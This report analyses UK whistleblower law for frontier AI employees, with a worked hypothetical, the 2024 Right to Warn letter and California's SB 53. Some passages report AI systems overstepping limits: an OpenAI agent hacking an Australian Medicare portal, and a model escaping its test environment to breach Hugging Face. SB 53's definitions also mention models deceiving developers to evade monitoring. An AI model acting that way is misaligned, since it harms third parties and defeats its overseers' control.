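# Whistleblower protection for frontier AI company employees: what a UK reform would need to cover

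## Why frontier AI companies raise a whistleblowing problem

Whistleblowing is when someone who works or used to work in an organisation discloses information about wrongdoing or danger there to someone who might act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblower protection laws make it unlawful for an employer to punish a worker for a disclosure that meets certain conditions. In the AI industry, whistleblowing mainly concerns the staff of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these employees test whether a new model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they see the results before anyone outside the company does.

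LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the textbook case as an employee who notices that their employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Real cases often differ. The whistleblower may be a contractor, may report something dangerous but legal, or may go to the company's own board instead of the government. Whether a statute protects them depends on how it treats each of these differences.

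### Grievances, leaks and resignations

A grievance is a complaint about the worker's own treatment, such as a missed promotion or a bullying manager. UK law uses a public interest test to distinguish whistleblowing from grievances. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) lists the factors employment tribunals consider when applying the test, including how many people the matter affects and how serious the wrongdoing is. The two can overlap. A researcher who reports a failed safety test and then loses her place on the project has a public concern and a private complaint, and her employer may prefer to discuss only the private complaint.

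A disclosure is a leak if the information leaves without the employer's permission, usually in secret and often to the press. A leak that exposes a danger can also be whistleblowing, but leaking a launch date is not.

Resignations in protest cause more confusion, because the person speaks publicly and at some personal sacrifice but may reveal no new fact. Fortune (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. A month later, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee why they had left, and its chair, Liam Byrne, referred to "whistleblower warnings" in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Most people use the word this way, but a whistleblower protection law covers disclosures of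 information, and an opinion about where the industry is heading may not count as information. The letter of July 2026 in which, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI development may not count either, because they were arguing for a policy.

### What a protection law does

If an employer can dismiss a worker who reports a crime, colleagues will notice and keep quiet next time. LawAI treats this as the basic reason for limiting an employer's freedom to choose whom it employs and on what terms. Whistleblower protection law lets the worker claim compensation or, in some systems, get the job back. It cannot stop a determined employer from retaliating, but it makes retaliation more expensive and so reduces the risk of speaking up.

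Whistleblowers give the authorities information that they would struggle to get in any other way. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, reports that whistleblower tips lay behind about 70% of the money that the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, nearly $53 billion. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, report, using older figures from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that whistleblowers detected 43% of frauds in private corporations and professional auditors detected 19%. These figures are good evidence that outside inspection misses a great deal. They are much weaker evidence of how many useful reports would come from an AI company, because fraud has a settled legal definition and agencies that pursue it. Officials who receive a report from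 an AI company may have neither a rule to enforce nor the staff to read a technical complaint.

### Four features of frontier AI work

Most evidence of safety problems at a frontier AI company stays inside the company. While anyone can sample a polluted river, the test results showing that a model can assist with a biological weapon are on the developer's own computers, as is evidence that the security around the model has failed. Even directors may not get a clear view. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it could not know how well they were working (The Spokesman-Review).

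The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, sees a model before release only if the developer agrees. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the Commons committee on 13 October 2026 that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed at the same hearing that the whole regime is voluntary for now.

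A company may also create a serious danger without breaking any law. LawAI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making a bioweapon once a user has tricked it past its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. It seems obvious that the law should protect her, but a statute that covers only reports of illegality would not do so unless the release broke some rule. The UK has few such rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report following the October hearing, found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and has not defined which risks are acceptable.

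Frontier companies give employees much of their pay in shares, so a disclosure that damages the firm's reputation may also reduce the worker's savings. This is a deterrent even if the employer makes no threats. The employer may also have some control over the shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Two years later, former employees gave the Commons committee similar evidence of contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for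 an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Finally, few employers offer comparable jobs. Someone who specialises in testing the largest models needs access to them, and only a handful of companies have them. An accountant who falls out with one firm can apply to hundreds of others, but a frontier safety researcher may have three or four realistic choices, and the people hiring there may well know her former managers. This is an inference from the structure of the industry, and the evidence for it is thinner than for the other features. Wiblin, however, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies are frightened of staff deciding that they work for "the bad guys", because that would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Scarce skills do give employees some leverage as a group, but it is less clear that they help one person who has accused her employer of hiding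 a test result, particularly if she has signed away the right to explain herself to the next employer.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 4 June 2024), an open letter from current and former employees, sets out most of this problem. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and two came from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

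The signatories argued that companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the company. They thought ordinary whistleblower protections did not solve this because those focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

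They put four requests to the companies:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate for such criticism by withholding an employee's earned financial stake;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise;
- to support a culture of open criticism in which staff may raise such concerns with those bodies or with the public, while protecting trade secrets;
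- not to retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories claimed the freedom to go to the public only while no adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that once there was one, staff should use it first, a concession that people often leave out.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", that it supported government regulation and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. It had also recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, though The Decoder pointed out that Altman was a member. A hotline meets at most part of the signatories' second request, which was for a route to regulators and independent experts as well as the board, with anonymity that an employee could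 verify without trusting the employer. The letter also sought voluntary commitments, which, as Cortese and colleagues observe, nobody can enforce without a legal requirement.

### What insiders could know in 2026

The best-documented recent example of the gap between what AI companies know and what outsiders know comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and hacked into it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident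 by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there opened the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it more than a week later. The public learned of the hack on 24 September, from reports such as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

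Press coverage focused on the 84 days between the first access and the email, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June. The shorter interval between OpenAI's discovery and the email matters more for whistleblowing, because employees cannot report an incident they don't know about, and for much of the 84 days there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew. From 12 August at the latest, some employees knew that their company's system had broken into a government server, but the government concerned did not find out for at least 29 days. OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, and it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A month may have been reasonable, but no outsider could have judged that at the time.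 OpenAI itself told the agency, and none of these accounts credits a whistleblower.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether US law would have protected that person. The example is useful because the report would have concerned a weakness in a test set-up, before there was any victim and probably before any offence.

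Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety and said its messages about their departure had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) gives both accounts. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. These cases do not establish retaliation, or that any of the four made a disclosure that a statute would cover. But a person who reports a danger at an AI company will nearly always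 be handling sensitive information, so the employer can cite a breach of information policy as the reason for dismissal whether or not it is retaliating.

### The case for doubt

A sceptic can fairly say that frontier AI companies have become more open since 2024. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. It also told MPs that it had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* quotes OpenAI's representative citing this as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. He also backed mandatory incident reporting, which a sceptic could argue would leave less for a whistleblower to reveal.

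The Medicare case counts against relying on this too heavily. OpenAI knew of the breach when it published the six reports but did not include it. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It is sensible to delay publication while a system's owner repairs it, but that does not explain why a month passed before the owner was told privately. Insiders would still be needed under a legal duty to report, since somebody has to notice when a company fails to comply. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower charity, made this point to TechTarget about a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which has no whistleblower section to help employees enforce it.

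The concern about secrets is a stronger objection. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. A public disclosure about a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it. These are strong reasons against a general right to publish, but much weaker reasons against protecting confidential reports to an official who can keep them secure. The 2024 signatories had accepted similar limits on disclosure.

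American lawyers disagree about whether general law already protects AI whistleblowers enough. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget that about 45 states restrict dismissals that go against public policy, and that this rule should cover AI developers with a valid concern about a catastrophe without their having to prove a violation. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, thought such people would have little federal protection unless their concern fitted an existing category such as securities fraud. LawAI adds that even lawyers often cannot predict whether judge-made protection will apply, which gives little reassurance to someone deciding whether to speak up.

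The sceptic has a better argument in Britain, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 already protects workers across industries. The government is also consulting on changes to the Act until 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The Commons committee's November report nevertheless lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Much depends on whether the Act covers dangers that break no law, and whether it gives workers someone to report to who would understand the concern.

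## How UK law protects a whistleblower today

Both answers depend on Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 and took full effect in July 1999. A worker's disclosure is a "protected disclosure" only if it meets every test in Part IVA for who she is, what she disclosed, what she believed about it and whom she told. A worker with important information can therefore still lose because she told the wrong person.

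In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher is an employee at the London office of a frontier AI company. The company has publicly promised to test each new model before release for its ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. She checks the latest model's records and finds that nobody ran the test, though the company has been selling access to the model for a week. No statute required the test. She emails the head of safety, gets no reply, and wonders whether to go to a regulator or a newspaper. A month later her manager takes her off the project.

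### Worker status

UK employment law divides people into employees, workers and the self-employed. National Law Review explains that employees have the strongest rights and the self-employed the fewest, and that a person's category depends on factors such as how much control the business has and whether the person must do the work themselves. Whistleblowing law protects both employees and workers. Part IVA also extends the definition of "worker" to some people not covered by other employment rights, such as agency staff who do not set their own terms and trainees on work experience. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several more, including members of limited liability partnerships, judges and applicants for certain NHS jobs.

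The researcher passes easily because she is an employee. She would also pass if a staffing agency had placed her with the company. Her employer under the Act would then be whoever mostly decided the terms of her work, which could well be the AI company. She could still be covered after resigning, because the Act's wording includes people who used to work for the company. Her position would be much weaker if she ran her own business testing models for several developers, and weaker still if she sat on the company's board as a non-executive director. The government is now asking whether the law should protect some of these people.

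Her working in London also matters, because these rules apply only in England, Wales and Scotland. Harris, Morris and colleagues therefore call them the Great Britain framework in *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. A colleague in Belfast would have to rely on Northern Ireland's own whistleblowing legislation.

### Information about a listed wrong

The Act protects a "disclosure of information", so an accusation with no facts in it may fail. A tribunal could treat the researcher's complaint as opinion if she writes only that management has stopped caring about safety. She would disclose information by writing that the release plan included a biological weapons test, that the logs contain no record of it being run, and that the model went on sale last Monday. Most real complaints mix facts and accusations, and the Court of Appeal held in Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth (2018)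 that an allegation can also be information if it has enough specific factual content. Her email meets this test if it sets out what she found.

She must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show at least one of the wrongs on the Act's list:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to somebody's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
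- sexual harassment;
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above.

The wrong can be in the past, under way or likely to happen. The worker does not have to prove it, but she must genuinely and reasonably believe that her information points to it. If a team in California had in fact run the test and stored the results on a system that the London office could not see, the researcher would have been mistaken. Her belief could still have been reasonable if she had checked the records where such results normally appear.

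Sexual harassment is the newest item, added to the list on 6 April 2026 according to Weightmans, another law firm. Workers previously had to argue that harassment came under one of the existing categories, such as a danger to health and safety, according to the government's factsheet on the change, *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The researcher has a similar problem. Nothing on the list mentions AI, a broken safety promise or a company taking an unacceptable risk, so she has to fit what she found into a category that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

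She would find it difficult to rely on the legal obligation category, even though it seems the obvious one. The Act covers failure to comply with "any legal obligation", which is broader than breach of a statute and includes obligations under foreign law. She could therefore look for a way in which the promise had become binding. The company might have guaranteed the test in a contract with a customer, or told investors that it had tested the model when it had not. A foreign law might require it to keep its published safety commitments. If she reasonably believed that any of these applied, she would have a good argument, even if she turned out to have misread the contract. If the company made the promise only in a blog post, she would probably struggle, because she must believe that it has broken a legal obligation, and a sincere feeling that the release was wrong or ought to be illegal is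 not enough.

The category of danger to health or safety suits her better, because it can protect a worker who reports a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The Act refers to the health or safety of "any individual", so the person in danger need not be a colleague or near the workplace. The employer need not be the direct cause either, which matters because an AI model would normally contribute to a biological attack only if somebody chose to misuse it. The employee in LawAI's bioweapon example would have a strong case under this category if she worked in London.

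The researcher's case is harder because she has no such result. The missing test shows only that the company does not know whether the model is dangerous. The company could argue that she has disclosed a gap in its paperwork and that the rest is speculation. It could add that the model has other safeguards and that its predecessor passed the same test. The Act also requires that the danger exists or is "likely". In Kraus v Penna (2004), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Very few people would say that any one model is more likely than not to contribute to a biological attack.

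She could reply that the Act refers to a person being endangered, which is different from being harmed. An airline that skips an engine inspection arguably endangers its passengers even if the plane lands safely, and she could say the same about releasing a model without a check that the company itself had thought necessary. The strength of this argument would depend on the other evidence. If the previous model had come close to the company's own danger threshold, or if an internal document described the test as essential for ruling out serious harm, her belief would look reasonable. Without such evidence, a tribunal could decide either way. Her expertise would probably help, since a specialist is better placed than most people to judge what a skipped test means, although the company could argue that a specialist should have known better.

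Oddly, the Act therefore gives clearer protection to staff at a company that tests a model and finds a danger than to staff at a company that does not test. The concealment category does not solve this, because it covers hiding information only if the information itself points to another wrong on the list. Even if the company had lied to the public by saying it had run the test, the researcher would still have to show a reasonable belief that a legal obligation had been broken or that somebody was in danger.

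The Act also excludes two kinds of disclosure. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it, which could affect researchers who handle classified material. A company's lawyer, or anyone else who received information in the course of giving legal advice, cannot rely on the Act to reveal what legal privilege protects. Neither exclusion affects the researcher, who found the gap in ordinary company records.

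### The public interest

The worker must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament introduced this requirement in 2013 and removed a rule that the worker had to act in good faith. A researcher who would enjoy embarrassing her manager can therefore still make a protected disclosure, as long as she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest.

The Act does not define the public interest. Tribunals use four considerations, often called the Chesterton factors after the Court of Appeal's decision in Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed (2017). As Stephenson Harwood summarise them, they are:

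- how many people the wrongdoing affects;
- which of their interests it affects, such as their safety or their money;
- the nature and seriousness of the wrongdoing;
- who the alleged wrongdoer is, since misconduct by a large organisation or a senior person tends to have wider consequences.

In Chesterton, a director at an estate agency complained that his employer had manipulated its accounts, reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including him. He won, even though he had an obvious personal stake and the people affected were well-paid colleagues. The case suggests the test is not very demanding where a worker can point to a reasonably large group with something serious to lose.

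The London researcher easily meets this requirement. A biological attack could threaten the lives of a very large number of people. The company is large and many people use its models. The only factor it might contest is the seriousness of the wrongdoing, particularly if somebody forgot to run the test rather than chose to skip it. But the other factors favour her so strongly that this would be unlikely to change the result. Her complaint about her own treatment would not matter much either, since she emailed the head of safety a month before her manager moved her.

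Some people the government consulted informally think the public interest test is too vague. But National Law Review reports that, according to the consultation document, the test is rarely disputed in practice because case law has made it clear enough. The test is unlikely to be a problem for the researcher, whose disclosure concerns biological weapons. If she loses on what she disclosed, it will probably be because a missing safety test does not match anything on the list of wrongs.

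### Who may receive the disclosure

A disclosure that passes all these tests is a "qualifying disclosure". It is protected only if it also goes to a recipient whom the Act permits, and the conditions are stricter for recipients further removed from the employer. The basic tests in the table are that the worker reasonably believes both that the information tends to show a listed wrong and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

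| Recipient | What the worker must reasonably believe | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, or another person responsible for the matter | The basic tests | None |
| Prescribed person (a regulator or other body that ministers have named) | The basic tests; the matter is within that body's remit; the information and any allegation are substantially true | None |
| Anybody else, such as a journalist or campaign group | The basic tests; the information and any allegation are substantially true | No personal gain; reasonable in all the circumstances; and the worker fears retaliation, or fears that evidence will disappear and no prescribed person covers the matter, or has already told the employer or a prescribed person |
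| Anybody else, where the matter is exceptionally serious | The basic tests; the information and any allegation are substantially true | No personal gain; the matter really is exceptionally serious; reasonable in all the circumstances, especially the choice of recipient |

A worker can also disclose information to a lawyer while getting legal advice, without meeting any of the extra conditions, so the researcher could safely talk to a solicitor before doing anything else. Disclosure to a government minister is protected only if the worker's employer is an individual whom ministers appoint or a public body whose members they appoint, so that route is not available to employees of a private AI company.

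Her email to the head of safety is the clearest part of the case, because it went to her employer. The Act would treat a report to an outside hotline the same way if the company's procedure allowed staff to use it. If she works for the UK arm of an American company and believes that the parent company decided to release the model, she may also be able to report to the parent, because the Act lets a worker report to another person whose conduct is mainly at issue.

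She did not have to tell the company first, because workers can generally go straight to a prescribed person, according to Legal 500. But she would have to choose the right one. Stephenson Harwood puts the number at more than 90, and the official list arranges them by sector. No statute required the test, so no regulator has the job of enforcing it. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that a skipped AI test fell within the remit of a listed body, even though ministers had written that remit for other subjects. If she told an expert body that was not listed for this subject, the law would treat her much as if she had told a stranger, even if that body understood the danger better than any regulator.

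She would have less trouble with the requirement that the information be "substantially true", because she would be reporting that nobody ran the test, and the logs show this. But the requirement also covers any allegation she makes along with the facts. If she told a regulator that the company had released a biological weapons tool, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that too, and she has none. She would be safer reporting the missing test and explaining why it worries her.

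Going to a newspaper is riskier. She has already told her employer substantially the same thing, so she meets one of the alternative conditions, and she is not asking for money. The remaining question is whether going to the press was reasonable. Under the Act, a tribunal must consider whom she told, how serious the matter is, whether it is continuing, what the employer did about her earlier report and whether she followed its procedure. It must also consider whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. The model is still on sale and the head of safety has not replied, and both facts help her. The company could answer that she should have tried a board member or a regulator before a journalist. A tribunal would probably be more sympathetic if she told the newspaper only that the test had not taken place than if she handed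 over documents on how to misuse the model.

It would be unwise for her to skip all this by relying on the Act's route for exceptionally serious matters when she has another route. The danger she has in mind, a possible biological weapon, is certainly exceptionally serious, but a tribunal could later decide that a missing test is not. For most of the Act's requirements, it is enough that the worker's belief was reasonable. This route requires the matter itself to be exceptionally serious, so if the tribunal decided it was not, her honest belief would not protect her.

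The company cannot close any of these routes by contract. Under the Act, a term in an agreement between a worker and her employer is void in so far as it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. But this helps her little while she is deciding what to do, because the term is void only if the disclosure is protected, and in her case she cannot be sure of that until a tribunal has ruled.

### Retaliation

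If the disclosure is protected, the last question is whether the employer punished the worker for making it. Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* gives a worker the right not to suffer "any detriment" on the ground that she made a protected disclosure. Detriment means harmful treatment short of dismissal, including a deliberate failure to act, such as withholding a promotion she would otherwise have received. Taking a safety researcher off her project is very likely to count as a detriment.

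The section also covers colleagues' conduct. If her teammates excluded her because of the email, she could bring a claim against them, and the law would treat the company as having excluded her too, whether or not it knew or approved. The company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent such behaviour.

An employee who is dismissed for whistleblowing must bring an unfair dismissal claim and show that the disclosure was the only or main reason. According to Legal 500, she can claim regardless of length of service, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply. A worker who is not an employee cannot claim unfair dismissal, but she can treat the loss of her contract as a detriment.

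In the invented case, the result would depend on why the manager moved her. The gap of only one month between the email and the move is suspicious, but the company may have another explanation. It might say that it was reorganising the team, or that she had broken its rules on sensitive information, which is what OpenAI said of the three researchers it dismissed. A tribunal would have to decide the real reason from the evidence. She would have a clear answer on her status, the public interest and her choice of recipient. The two sides would contest whether a missing test tends to show a danger and why she lost her place on the project.

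### What happens to the concern itself

These legal tests have little bearing on whether anyone runs the missing safety test. If the company retaliates, the researcher can bring a claim under the Act and a tribunal can award her compensation, but she cannot use the Act to make the company investigate what she reported. The head of safety did nothing unlawful under Part IVA by ignoring her email. Legal 500 confirms that, outside sectors with their own rules, whistleblowing law places no general duty on employers to have a whistleblowing policy, investigate a disclosure or tell the worker the outcome.

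The Act also does not oblige a prescribed person to investigate. It allows ministers to require these bodies to publish annual reports on the disclosures they receive, without details that would identify the worker or the employer. The annual reports could show how many disclosures a regulator had received, but would not require the regulator to act on them.

So the researcher could win her case while the company went on selling an untested model. Or the company might thank her, run the test, find a serious problem and withdraw the model, and the Act would have played no direct part because nobody had retaliated. Leaving safety to regulators rather than employment tribunals is reasonable in banking or aviation, where a regulator has the powers and expertise to follow up a report. The UK has no such regulator for frontier AI, so when a worker raises a concern, there may be no outside body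 able to act on it.

Harris and colleagues say that the framework had three aims from the start: to enable disclosures, to protect workers, and to support a culture in which identifying a concern leads to action. The Act has detailed rules for the first two. For the third, it relies mostly on employers wanting to know about problems before they become public. Many do, but an employer that already knows it skipped a test and wants to keep that quiet has less reason to act.

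### The 2026 consultation

In July 2025 the business department published an independent review it had commissioned from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). In a written answer to Parliament that November, *Disclosure of Information* (Dearden, 2025), the minister Kate Dearden said that the framework might not be working as well as intended and that the review had made no formal recommendations. In April 2026, in another answer with the same title (Dearden, 2026), she said that the government planned to consult in the summer.

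The consultation eventually opened on 12 October 2026 and closes on 8 January 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is running it with the Attorney General's Office, the Home Office and the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major fraud and corruption. The consultation covers all of Part IVA and is not specifically about AI.

The government is asking whether the law should protect more groups, such as non-executive directors and some self-employed people, and whether the public interest test needs clearer guidance. It also asks whether the list of wrongs adequately covers the risks of increasingly capable AI, along with corruption, misuse of public funds and abuse of authority. Another question is whether workers who go to a prescribed person should still have to believe that their information is substantially true, and whether disclosures to trade union officials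 should have their own route. The government may require employers with 50 or more staff, and all public sector employers, to set up proper procedures and follow up on disclosures, or it may only improve its guidance. It asks whether to extend the deadline for interim relief (an early order that keeps a dismissed employee's job or pay in place until the tribunal decides the case) from seven days to 14, and whether an independent body or an AI-assisted tool should guide workers through the system. It also proposes that the Serious Fraud Office should pay rewards to people who report economic crime.

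Some of these changes would help the London researcher much more than others. Adding AI risks to the list of wrongs could settle the most doubtful part of her case, if the wording covered a missing test as well as a bad result. A duty to follow up on disclosures would mean the head of safety could not simply ignore her email. Removing the "substantially true" requirement would help her little because she has the logs, but it could greatly help a colleague who had only heard about the missing test from someone else.

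These are still only options. Legal 500 reported on 23 November that the law had not changed, and Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), published on 3 December, gives 2027 as the expected date of the government's response. Until Parliament changes the law, a researcher who finds a missing test has to rely on the current Act.

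## What US and EU laws provide for AI workers

Most frontier AI companies are based in California, so LawAI considers that state's whistleblower statute the most important one for their staff. If the London researcher worked in San Francisco, she would probably have a stronger case than she has in Britain, because California now requires the largest AI companies to keep the safety promises in their published plans. She might also have a strong case in Dublin or Paris, where EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI workers, although a bill to create one has been before the Senate since May 2025.

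### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of federal, state or local law. She can take the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employers may not adopt rules or policies that prevent these disclosures.

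The "reasonable cause to believe" standard is similar to the UK's reasonable belief test and generally favours whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Section 1102.5 has a serious gap because it covers only reports of illegality. In LawAI's bioweapon example, it would protect the employee only if the release broke some rule, whereas in London she could rely on the 1996 Act's health or safety category. California's general statute therefore protects AI workers less than the 1996 Act does when they report dangers that break no law.

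It also leaves out contractors. LawAI points out that frontier companies often use them for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other safety evaluations. Some of the people most likely to see a dangerous result therefore have no claim. But a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

### New duties under SB 53

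The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It imposes AI safety duties on companies, which gives employees more violations to report under section 1102.5. It also lets certain employees report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law.

The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Companies have released many newer models since then, so the number has probably risen.

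A large developer must publish and comply with a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

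These duties would change the researcher's case if her employer were a large developer whose framework promised a biological weapons test before each release. The company would have broken California law by skipping the test, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it to the state. She would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that she worked on safety. LawAI regards this increase in reportable violations as SB 53's major success. It adds that employees can for the first time correct a company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

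She would have a harder time if the promise appeared only in a blog post. She could argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the company may have intended to run the test when it made the promise.

SB 53 could also help a researcher in London who works for the UK arm of a Californian company. The 1996 Act covers breaches of foreign legal obligations, so she could argue that skipping the test broke SB 53. She would need reasonable grounds to think that SB 53 applied to the company and that the framework required the test, but she could avoid the difficult question of whether a missing test endangers anybody.

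### Catastrophic risks that break no law

Where there is no violation to report, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act lists four such incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
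- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably make a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

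- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

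Some very serious dangers fall outside this definition. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to count, and that hundreds of deaths may not count if they would happen in separate incidents. A cyberattack does not count, however large, if a person directs the model to carry it out. LawAI's guide to designing whistleblower laws notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 did not cover a model that provides extremely effective help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. The final Act does not treat that as a catastrophic risk either.

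An employee also has to estimate the possible harm before it happens, and LawAI worries that this will discourage people from reporting. In the missing test example, the researcher does not know what the test would have found, so she would struggle to say whether more than 50 people were at risk.

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The Act does not define a federal authority, and LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress. LawAI also finds no explicit protection for public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The attorney general may also be unable to do much with a report, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

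The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency, but must first seriously consider any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. The Act exempts these reports from public records requests but does not require the attorney general to keep the employee's identity confidential, an omission that LawAI criticises.

### The internal channel

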